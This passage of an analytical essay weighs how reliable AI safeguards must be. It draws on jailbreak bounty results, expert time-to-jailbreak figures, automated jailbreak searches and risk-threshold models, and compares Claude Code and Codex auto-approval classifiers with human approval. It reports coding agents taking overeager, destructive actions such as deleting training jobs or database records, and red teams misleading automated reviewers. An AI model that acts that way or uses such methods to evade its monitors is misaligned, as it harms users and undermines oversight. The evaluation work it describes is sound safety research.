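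The tests also changed between systems. For the last two, Cunningham and colleagues raised the top reward to $35,000, gave testers sample questions with marking schemes, and replaced four of the eight target questions. Those changes probably made testers more effective, which would count in favour of the newer systems. But the researchers also reduced the reward for attacks that answered fewer questions, so some testers may not have bothered to develop or submit such attacks.

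Cunningham and colleagues use "universal" in two senses. Their definition requires a jailbreak to work consistently on only a majority of the target questions, but when they report that nobody found a universal jailbreak in the final system, they mean that no attack answered all eight. The attack they found answered at least six of the eight, so it was arguably universal by their own definition.

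### How long AISI's experts need

The AI Security Institute (AISI) measures effort more directly, by timing its own specialists. The main example in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) is a pair of unnamed models released six months apart, which the team attacked with requests about biological misuse. The earlier model took 10 minutes to jailbreak, because a publicly known method worked on it. The later one took more than seven hours and required a new method. Once found, the jailbreaks had success rates of 98% and 89%, respectively.

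Seven hours was close to the best result at the time. Jailbreaking two recent models from different companies took 30 minutes and five hours. On a single model, a jailbreak for biological misuse took five hours and one for another kind of harmful request took 10 minutes. AISI attributes these differences mostly to how much work a company has put into its defences. More capable models were barely more resistant than less capable ones, and AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested.

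Newer models have not clearly taken longer to jailbreak. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that Davies's team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. For Fable 5, in June 2026, SC Media reports that within a few hours AISI had a jailbreak that worked for single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two days, the team could also get the model to take several harmful steps in a row as an agent, but not to complete long malicious tasks. The article quotes a description of these findings as "interim results from a compressed testing window".

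These figures can't be read as a trend, because they cover different subjects and the attackers are changing too. Davies calls time to attack a "pretty rough metric" and says that whenever defenders made progress, his team came up with more sophisticated attacks. A constant six hours could therefore mean that defences have improved about as fast as the experts. The figures don't measure how long a novice would need, though AISI expects it to be far longer. Turning any of these times into a level of risk would also require estimating who is likely to try and how long they would persist.

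### When someone else has done the work

Only the first attacker has to spend time finding a jailbreak. If someone spends 30 hours on a method and shares it with 99 others, the average time is 18 minutes each. AISI's 10-minute result shows how quickly a model can be jailbroken when it is still vulnerable to a method already in circulation.

Automation also reduces the cost. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, measured the cost in dollars for FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests safeguards. They collected jailbreak methods, mostly from public sources, and tried 1,000 random combinations on each of four leading models in July 2026. They counted a combination as universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one of five fields (hacking and four types of weapon).

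| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 chosen by experts | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

These results partly support the view, because they show that effort differs between models, by more than a hundredfold on the researchers' estimate. But the zeros apply only to this search method. Timm and colleagues left out the often more powerful methods that adjust an attack according to how the target responds. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, from AI Frontiers, mentions a universal jailbreak that did get help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had already announced in February 2026 that an automated technique could generate universal jailbreaks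 against the best-defended systems.

The effort an attacker needs can also drop sharply for reasons unrelated to the classifier's quality. Cunningham and colleagues found during testing that bugs in the surrounding software could act as jailbreaks, and they warn that such a bug can make even a perfect classifier useless.

The developers' main reply is that they can repair what they find. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 users' data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, and pays outsiders to report them. In Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company says that within weeks of learning about one bypass it had trained a classifier that blocks it more than 99% of the time, although the new classifier also flags more harmless coding requests. OpenAI runs automated searches for universal jailbreaks itself and uses the results to improve its safeguards. On its own set of cyber jailbreak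 tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. (That is a rate per request, not a measure of effort.)

Repairs make a shared jailbreak less useful, because the company is more likely to notice a method that many people use. They do much less against an attacker who keeps a method secret. They also do nothing for copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded, because the developer can't fix them. AISI needed only 20 minutes to get past the safeguards on one open-weight model.

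Timm and colleagues point out that people blocked by one company's safeguards could look for another model that will help them. If a $58 search gets past the safeguards on a model that is good enough for their purpose, it matters little that a better-defended model takes hundreds of hours to break. Strong safeguards matter most on a model with a dangerous ability that no poorly defended model has yet. AISI doesn't expect safeguards to prevent all misuse, but thinks they can delay the point at which a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available, which gives society time to prepare.

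### Paid testers and real attackers

All of these times come from people looking for jailbreaks for money or as their job, under conditions that a criminal wouldn't have. In some ways the tests were easier than a real attack. Anthropic notes that an automatic grader told participants in the 2025 challenge whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon could find out only by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged for the whole week, but in normal operation it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered them and updated the classifiers after a successful jailbreak.

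In other ways the tests may underestimate attackers. A prize of $35,000 buys a limited amount of a skilled person's time, and a hostile government could pay for much more. The best evidence is in a footnote to the 2026 paper, where Cunningham and colleagues report that experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, with substantial effort and automated tools. Participants in the programme made 569,000 queries without finding a jailbreak that got the system to answer all eight questions.

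A bounty programme that ends without a universal jailbreak doesn't show that attackers can't find one. Participants in the programme found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but testers outside it did. The paper reports no universal jailbreak for the final system, although that system received about a third as many queries as the two-stage one.

### Harms that need only one answer

The argument for measuring universal jailbreaks assumes that the attacker needs many answers. This is plausible for someone with little training who wants to make a biological weapon. It is less plausible for a specialist stuck on one step. The discovery rate would not count an attack that solved only that step. An attack that gets full answers to five of the eight questions doesn't count as a high-risk vulnerability either.

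Hacking is a harder case for this view, because a single serious flaw in widely used software can be enough for an attack. This became a public dispute after Anthropic launched Fable 5. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker soon claimed to have jailbroken the model, and that Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak. Then researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards that got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch, the US government restricted foreign nationals' access to the model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut the model down for everyone until the end of the month.

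Anthropic objected that this was a narrow jailbreak and no reason to recall a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. It argued that the same standard would stop practically every new model from every leading company, since all of them are vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks. It also found that every other model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. According to Anthropic, the government's letter gave no details of its concern, so it isn't clear whether officials rejected the distinction between narrow and universal jailbreaks or thought this one was more dangerous than Anthropic did.

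Anthropic's reply relies less on effort than on what the attacker gained. If a free tool can already find the same flaw, it hardly matters how easy the jailbreak was. The company has since proposed a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks that takes both into account. Anthropic suggests scoring each jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many different tasks it works on
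- how little work it takes to turn the method into an attack
- how easily an attacker could get hold of the method

A method that is already public gets the highest score on the last point, and one that took months of specialist work and remains confidential gets zero. The total gives a provisional level from 0 to 4, but a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new is always at level 0. Narrow jailbreaks tend to score lower because breadth counts towards the total. However, the draft allows Anthropic to raise the level if a single output is dangerous enough, such as a new, critical flaw in widely deployed software, even when the method is narrow or unreliable.

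## The view that the requirement follows from a tolerable level of risk

A guardrail that misses 5% of attacks might be good enough for a service that nobody seriously tries to misuse, but far too weak for one that attracts people who want to build weapons. On this view, the acceptable miss rate can be calculated only from the expected number of attempts, the harm each success could do and the level of risk to tolerate.

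In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, AISI asks what developers should measure about their safeguards and what threshold on that measure corresponds to a given level of risk. Without an answer, a developer can report a miss rate of 1% or 30 hours of expert effort and still not know whether to release the model.

### Working back to a miss rate

Suppose that people make N serious attempts a year to get dangerous help from a model. A fraction m of these attempts get past the guardrail, and each one that does has a probability q of ending in disaster. The expected number of disasters a year is N × m × q. If the most we will tolerate is R disasters a year, then

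m ≤ R / (N × q)

If there are 1,000 serious attempts a year, each miss has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, and the tolerable level is 0.01 disasters a year (one per century), then the miss rate can be at most 0.01 / (1,000 × 0.01), or 0.1%. A guardrail with 95% detection would miss 50 attempts a year, leading to an expected 0.5 disasters a year, fifty times the limit.

The 0.1% applies to a whole attempt, however many times the attacker tries. If each attacker gets 50 independent tries and needs only one to work, the miss rate per try, x, has to satisfy

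1 − (1 − x)⁵⁰ ≤ 0.001

which gives about 0.002%. Real tries are correlated, so retrying usually helps less than this formula implies, and the true requirement is somewhere between 0.002% and 0.1% per try.

Changing the inputs changes the answer enormously:

| Serious attempts a year | Chance of disaster per miss | Tolerated disasters a year | Highest miss rate per attempt | Highest miss rate per try (50 tries) |
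|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.1% | 0.002% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.01 | 1% | 0.02% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.0000001 | 0.000001% | 0.00000002% |

With ten attempts a year and a 0.1% chance of disaster, the service doesn't need a guardrail. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives the tolerance in the last row, a one-in-ten-million annual chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people, as an example of a limit a developer might set. With that limit and the same attackers, the guardrail could miss only one attempt in 100 million.

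The same arithmetic applies to the invented chat service, whose guardrail missed five of 100 harmful exchanges. If those 100 came from 100 serious attackers in one year, and each miss had a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the expected number of disasters would be 0.05, five times the tolerance of 0.01. If 99 of the 100 came from people who were only curious, the same 95% detection rate would give about 0.0005 expected disasters, well within the tolerance.

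### An estimate for cyberattacks

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), Anterola, Ball and colleagues tried this kind of calculation for hacking. For each type of attack, they multiplied the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtracted the harm that would have happened without AI. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. They estimated that public access to a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion.

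They then calculated that keeping the added harm below $1 billion a year would require safeguards to cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access, and that a $500 million limit would require about 0.74%. These percentages apply to all the safeguards together, including identity checks, monitoring and account bans, so a classifier used with other safeguards could miss more than 1.5%.

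The 1.5% is very uncertain. The $500 billion estimate has a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and the added harm scales with it, so the limit on exposure could range from about 7.4% to 0.74% from this alone. About 73% of the added harm comes from phishing and other common attacks. Defenders also use AI against these attacks, but the calculation leaves out their use of it. If defenders cancelled out all of this harm, about $18 billion would remain and the limit would rise to about 5.5%. Anterola and colleagues also assumed how much each form of restricted access reduces exposure, because they had no source for it. They present the 1.5% as a target for auditors to check, and don't claim that any existing system of restricted access meets it. They are much more confident that unrestricted public access to such a model would cause more than $1 billion in added harm, because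 this holds across the whole interval.

For biological weapons, they decided that the evidence was too thin to give any estimate. Researchers can check a cyber estimate against records of past breaches, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there is almost nothing to check an estimate against. It's also hard to say how much a model's help matters. An attack succeeds only if every stage succeeds, so good advice on planning may add little while laboratory work remains the bottleneck. Anterola and colleagues warn that automation is making laboratory work less of an obstacle. The lack of an estimate is a serious gap in the view, since biological weapons are one of the main reasons companies built jailbreak guardrails.

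### From evasion time to risk

In practice, a guardrail mostly slows attackers down, and some of them give up. The simple inversion leaves this out because it treats each attempt as either stopped or missed. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from AISI, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research and elsewhere, describes a way to estimate risk from the time attackers lose.

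The model covers novices, meaning people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm by one specified route.

1. Experts on the threat write a representative set of harmful requests.
2. A red team (people paid to attack the system) tries to get those requests answered. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unguarded model would give.
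3. The developer plots an evasion-cost curve for each tester, which relates the time spent evading safeguards to the number of requests fulfilled.
4. The developer adds time for account bans. Banning testers would slow down the main test, so it tells them when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their time. A separate team measures how long it takes to get round the identity checks and open a new account.
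5. Experts estimate how much time novices are willing to spend on an attempt, and how the chance of success grows with time, both with no assistant and with an unguarded one.
6. The developer stretches the success curve for the unguarded assistant to allow for the evasion time, and calculates how much risk the guarded assistant adds.

The mathematics needs these quantities:

- a is the expected number of attempts a year, and D is the expected damage from each success.
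- f(t) is the probability density of the time t that a novice invests.
- p_none(t), p_pre(t) and p_post(t) are the chances of success after time t with no assistant, with an unguarded one and with a guarded one.
- Q is the number of harmful requests that a novice makes per unit of time with the unguarded assistant.
- E(r) is the total time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests. It varies between attackers.

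A novice with the unguarded assistant makes r requests in time r/Q. With safeguards, getting to the same point takes an extra E(r), so

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

The risk with the guarded assistant and the risk with no assistant are then

R(post) = aD ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

R(none) = aD ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

and the uplift, the risk that the assistant adds, is

U = R(post) − R(none)

The paper's equation for R(none) uses p_pre, but its definitions require p_none, which is used here. With p_pre, R(none) would equal the risk from the unguarded assistant. Safeguards can only slow an attacker down, so R(post) can never exceed that risk. The calculated uplift would therefore never be positive, and every guarded assistant would look harmless.

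### An example with ten weeks of delay

Suppose that novices make 100 attempts a year. An attempt that lasts long enough has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, and one that the novice abandons earlier has none. How long is long enough depends on the assistant:

| | Weeks needed | Attempts that last that long | Expected disasters a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 40 | 4 | 0.004 |
| Unguarded assistant | 20 | 40 | 0.040 |
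| Guarded assistant | 30 | 10 | 0.010 |

Evading the safeguards takes an attacker ten more weeks, which cuts the number of attempts that last long enough from 40 to 10. The assistant adds 0.036 disasters a year without safeguards and 0.006 with them. A developer that tolerates 0.01 added disasters a year can therefore release the assistant only with the safeguards.

This calculation doesn't include a miss rate. The ten-week delay could come from a classifier that misses 5% of attempts combined with strict account bans, or from a better classifier with no bans. The result depends on how many people the delay discourages. If 36 of the 40 novices who would spend 20 weeks on the project would also spend 30, the same safeguards would leave an uplift of 0.032, more than three times the tolerance.

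In this model, universal jailbreaks are also a concern because E(r) jumps only once, while the attacker looks for the method, and then stays almost flat. If the attacker had to find a new trick for every question, E(r) would keep rising as the project went on. The one tester who succeeded against the final version of Anthropic's newer classifiers spent 30 hours on it, and even that would hardly change how many people persist with a project lasting months. Novices would presumably need longer, unless someone shared the method with them.

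### The model's assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions. They accept that some are false, but think developers can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk.

1. Novices succeed only if they spend at least two weeks on the attempt.
2. The number of attempts a year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over time.
3. Attempts are independent of each other.
4. The assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.
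5. Novices make the same requests as they would to an unguarded assistant, in the same order, and simply spend longer on evasion.
6. Novices aim to fulfil a fixed number of requests a day and gain little from more.

The two-week minimum fails for fast harms. If someone can get one piece of attack code and use it the same afternoon, the model doesn't count the attempt, and the developer has no time to react. Clymer and colleagues allow the developer a month to fix a weakness, and simulate a sudden safeguard failure to check whether a month is soon enough. They leave fast harms as an open question.

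Clymer and colleagues accept that their argument is hard to justify when a few requests can do significant harm. The argument assumes a steady number of requests a day, which doesn't describe an attacker who needs only one answer, and a curve based on a large set of requests is a poor guide to how long that answer would take to get. The argument is also harder to justify when there are many routes to the same kind of harm, as in hacking, because no set of test requests can cover them all. They suggest testing the requests that should be easiest to get answered, such as those closest to legitimate work. If attackers can't get those answered, they probably can't get the others answered either.

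Some of the other assumptions could fail even for slow projects. News of a working jailbreak might encourage more attempts. An assistant might make a successful attack more destructive as well as quicker. Attackers might also change their plans when the guardrail blocks a question, for example by looking up that answer elsewhere and using the assistant only for requests that get through. The proposed test partly allows for this, since testers can attempt the requests in any order, including easiest first.

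### Principles and safety cases

A risk estimate is useful only if the developer has a process for acting on it. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) sets out a general five-step process.

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, which attackers they must stop and what the developer is assuming.
2. Describe the planned safeguards. Some stop a user from getting harmful output, some keep dangerous people from using the system at all, and some keep the other safeguards working over time.
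3. Gather evidence that the safeguards are good enough, for instance from red teams, fixed sets of test prompts and automated attacks. Outsiders should either produce this evidence or review it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because people will develop new jailbreaks after release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write down the justification so that others can criticise it.

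AISI does not specify a miss rate or a level of risk at any step. Its example requirement, that safeguards must prevent users from carrying out malicious cyberattacks, has no number either. A developer who followed the steps would still need something like the uplift model to decide how much prevention is enough.

Clymer and colleagues' model provides a number for the final step, as part of a safety case. Buhl and colleagues explain that a safety case has four parts: an objective the system must meet, an argument that it does, evidence for each claim in the argument, and the scope in which the argument applies. Developers in industries such as nuclear power and aviation already write safety cases. A reviewer should assume the system is unsafe unless the developer's argument is convincing.

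The objective in Clymer and colleagues' example is to keep the assistant's added risk below a threshold T. The argument rests on three main claims:

- The assistant can push risk above T only by helping novices along one specified route to harm.
- As long as the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its procedures, the risk from that route stays below T.
- The developer will keep the safeguards in place and effective for as long as people can use the assistant.

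The middle claim needs the most support. The developer has to show that it would correct a dangerous deployment within a month, that the red team is more skilled than the novices it represents, that the tested safeguards are no stronger than the real ones, and that the uplift model doesn't underestimate the risk now or a month ahead. The suggested practical steps include paying the red team well for breaking the safeguards and excluding testers who own shares in the company, because they would gain from a release.

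But the example lists only "expert assessment" as evidence that the test requests are representative and that the model's assumptions and inputs are conservative. A reader who follows every step of the argument must still take the most important numbers on trust. Buhl and colleagues report a similar criticism from other industries, where some researchers think safety cases give false assurance because they are hard to write and review well. There is little direct evidence that safety cases make systems safer, although most people who work with them consider them effective.

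Developers also need more than one reliability requirement per model. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends judging safeguards separately for each major form of access and setting stricter requirements for models that give more help with biological work. Both recommendations are consistent with deriving the requirement from a tolerable level of risk, because the number of attackers varies with the customers, and each missed attack is more dangerous when the model is more capable.

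### The objection that the inputs are guesses

Critics can accept the arithmetic but object that nobody knows what numbers to put into it, and supporters of the approach largely agree that this is a problem. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung consider limits on risk more principled than limits on what a model can do, but they think risk estimates are too unreliable to settle decisions alone and recommend using them to inform decisions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, described risk thresholds in its *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) as the most direct link to effects on society but hard to implement at present. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), evidence on how well AI controls work is also "severely limited", partly because many of the controls are so new.

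In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues compared predictions with the results of a trial that tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. Before the results, they surveyed 77 people, of whom 47 were specialists in biosecurity or virology and 30 were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. The trial had 153 participants and lasted eight weeks.

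| | Success with internet only | Success with internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The typical respondent expected AI to more than double the success rate, but the trial found no statistically significant difference. The virologists, who knew the most about the work, were the furthest off. (The models dated from mid-2025, so the result says little about what current ones can do.)

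The respondents disagreed far more about the risk of disaster. Their median estimate of the chance that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, was 0.3%, but the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. If experts disagreed that much about N × q in the simple inversion, the highest acceptable miss rate could be 0.1% on one expert's figures and 20% on another's. The range of estimates narrowed considerably after respondents saw the trial's results and each other's forecasts, so some of the disagreement came from a lack of shared information.

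Experts have also underestimated how quickly AI would improve. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute reports that most participants didn't expect AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. A developer therefore can't correct expert estimates by assuming that experts always exaggerate.

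The same survey is one of the few attempts to estimate how much safeguards reduce risk. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With protection against jailbreaks and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, the estimate fell to 0.4%. The experts thus expected the two measures to remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. But they judged the measures together and didn't say how many jailbreaks the protection would have to stop, so a miss rate can't be calculated from their answers.

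There is some evidence that experts' estimates aren't arbitrary. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a check in which the researchers replaced three of their estimates for a cyberattack with false ones and rewrote the reasoning to match. They told the expert reviewer that the scenario might contain false values, but not which ones. On all three, the reviewer's opinion was closer to the original estimate than to the false one. However, the check involved only one reviewer and three estimates, and agreement between the reviewer and the researchers doesn't show that either was right.

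Clymer and colleagues reply that an uncertain model is "generally more helpful than no model at all". They call theirs a toy model, and advise caution when a decision depends heavily on its details. Their defence is reasonable, because a developer who refuses to estimate the number of attackers still has to decide whether to release the AI model, and will rely on an unstated guess. Writing the guesses down lets other people challenge them and shows which ones matter. In the example with ten weeks of delay, the developer would learn more from studying how long attackers persist than from measuring the classifier's miss rate more precisely.

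The reply is weaker if a developer wants a single miss rate to aim for. With the first set of invented numbers, the limit was 0.1% per attempt. If the number of attempts and the chance of disaster per miss could each be ten times higher or lower, the limit could be anywhere from 0.001% to 10%. A cautious developer would choose 0.001%, but Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations can "cry wolf" and burden companies needlessly. Even with better data, people would still have to decide how much risk to tolerate, which depends on how they weigh a small chance of disaster against the model's benefits.

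## The view that a guardrail need only beat the alternative

A developer can compare a guardrail with what would be there without it, even if they can't estimate how many people will attempt harm or say how much risk to tolerate. On this view, a guardrail that misses 17% of dangerous actions is worth having if people would otherwise let more through, but not if they would let fewer through.

The clearest case is auto mode in Claude Code, because its classifier took over a job that people were already doing. Before auto mode, the agent asked the user to approve most commands and file changes, so the classifier has a human miss rate to beat. Jailbreak classifiers have no such baseline, because people never approved a chatbot's answers individually.

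### How auto mode decides

According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, each action goes through a fixed order of checks.

1. If the user or their organisation has written a rule for this kind of action (allow it, forbid it or always ask), that rule usually settles the matter.
2. Claude Code lets through actions that only read, and most edits to files in the project folder.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier. This is mainly shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) and network requests.
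4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The first step has an exception. Many users have written rules that allow any command starting with the name of a programming language, which lets the agent run almost anything. Auto mode suspends these broad rules because otherwise the classifier would never receive the riskiest commands.

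The classifier is a language model, by default Claude Sonnet 5. It receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something, or the files and web pages the agent has read, which might contain an attacker's instructions. The classifier therefore sometimes lacks facts it needs. For example, if the agent tries to cancel a job on a shared computer, the classifier may be unable to tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

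The classifier has to decide whether the user authorised this particular action, which is a stricter test than whether the action serves the user's goal. In one example from Anthropic, an employee asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing records, and the classifier blocked the agent when it tried to use a role with full administrative control. In another session, the classifier stopped the agent from shutting down processes across about 2,000 groups of containers and deleting training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs.

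### The March 2026 figure

When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, it wrote that whether a 17% miss rate on real overeager actions is acceptable "depends on what you're comparing against". Auto mode was a substantial improvement for users who had switched off all permission prompts, but arguably worse for users who carefully checked every action. Anthropic meant it for the first group, and for tasks where careful checking wasn't worth the trouble.

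The 52 actions behind that figure can't show how well people do at the same job, because Anthropic collected them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore leaves out any action that nobody noticed.

### The August 2026 studies

In August Anthropic made auto mode the default on most of its plans, including for people who had been approving actions themselves. The company argued that typical approval is far worse than careful approval, and its main evidence was an experiment with 1,053 paid testers.

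The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the research company running the study recorded whether the tester approved it. (Nothing dangerous ever ran.) Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier. Its published counts imply these results:

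| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier stopped 89%. Together they would have stopped 89.6%, so review by these testers would have added almost nothing. The testers also got worse as a session went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

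The gap is too large to dismiss easily, but the setting probably made people less careful than usual. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed it. Anthropic also reports no false-alarm rate from this study for either side, even though a reviewer who refused every prompt would have scored 100%. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas an overeager action often looks like a sensible next step. In March, the classifier missed more overeager actions (17%) than planted commands (11%), although Anthropic has changed it since.

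The second study used real sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode ones. The manually approved sessions also had a higher rate at every other level of severity that Anthropic tested.

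This is better evidence about real work, but users chose their own mode. Those who opted into auto mode may have been more skilled, or may have kept it for safer tasks. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. If each mode had 10,000 sessions, six of them seriously harmful, the modes would be equally safe. But if the systems flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 auto-mode ones, including all six harmful sessions in each mode, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions it examined or how often each mode triggered a flag. The grading model might also overlook the same harms that the classifier does, which would make auto mode look safer than it is.

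The third set of results came from Apollo Research, which spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared the attacks that had worked, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public. When Apollo retested the classifier on attacks that Anthropic had never received, it caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across all the attacks, including the ones Anthropic had studied, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These results show that the classifier improved, but not that it beats human approval, because no people faced the same attacks.

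### People who approve without looking

The general case for a classifier like this one is that an imperfect check that people leave on could prevent more harm than a better one that they ignore or disable. A prompt that people approve without reading protects nobody, and it interrupts them so often that many turn the protection off.

Anthropic's usage data support the second part of this. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files, and in 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval.

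If dangerous actions were spread evenly across sessions, a quarter of them would go unchecked, so the overall miss rate would be at least 25% even if everyone else reviewed perfectly. That is worse than either of the classifier's figures. But this supports offering auto mode more than making it the default. People who have already chosen another default keep it unless they accept a one-time invitation to switch, so the new default mostly affects people who were still receiving prompts. Some of the bypassed sessions also run in isolated containers, where Anthropic recommends bypassing checks.

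The most quoted figure, that users approve 97% of prompts, is weaker evidence of inattention than it looks, because a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all requests if nearly all were harmless. Even OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99%. The testers' decline over a session and developers' own accounts are stronger evidence. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said that they often approve at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote.

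People do much better in some conditions. Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) had participants supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went further than they should have. Participants who reviewed each action manually let through 40.3% of these seven and refused about 60%, more than four times the rate of Anthropic's testers. But supervising was their whole task, and overreaching actions were frequent. A developer who sees one dangerous command in hundreds of prompts, while trying to finish something else, is closer to the testers' situation.

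Yan's experiment also compared manual approval with an automated reviewer and with rules that participants wrote in advance. Among the first 94 participants, the rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than manual approval and 19 points less than the automated reviewer. Manual approval therefore blocked about six points more than the automated reviewer, though the groups of 34 and 44 people were too small to establish a difference of that size. The reviewer also wasn't Claude Code's classifier, but the result is a reason not to assume that any automated check will beat a person.

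Careless approvals can also mislead a classifier. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They concluded that permission systems shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue. In some of auto mode's misses in March, the classifier made the related mistake of treating a user's approval of one action as consent to a similar one later.

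### OpenAI's comparable mode

OpenAI released a similar mode for Codex, its coding agent, in April 2026. Codex works inside a sandbox, and a separate agent reviews its requests to act outside it. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) justify the mode much the same way, by pointing to users who approve commands they don't understand or give the agent full access. In their illustration from OpenAI's own use, 720 of 10,000 actions would have interrupted a person. The reviewer approved 713 of these and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

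On artificial test cases, the reviewer stopped 90.3% of overeager actions. It stopped 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code or send data out, but that fell to 90.2% when the test also included attempts to delete or tamper with data. Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the additional attacks it missed too minor to block. They didn't report how well people did on the same cases, so the claim that the reviewer is safer than manual approval rests on the argument from fatigue. They also found cases in which red teams misled the reviewer into approving commands.

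The possible consequences of a miss differ between the two designs. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the mode as changing who reviews actions without giving the agent new permissions. Actions inside the sandbox get no review, but the sandbox limits the damage they can do. Claude Code's auto mode can run inside a sandbox but doesn't require one. OpenAI's reviewer also receives the results of the agent's actions, which gives it more context than Anthropic's classifier has but could expose it to planted instructions.

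### Choosing the right alternative

A guardrail can outperform an inattentive person and still be unreliable. A filter that stopped 20% of the commands in Anthropic's experiment would have done better than the testers, but it would have let through 842 of the 1,053. Comparing two options can show which is safer, but not whether either is safe enough. A company could also make its guardrail look better by keeping the old prompts as annoying and uninformative as possible.

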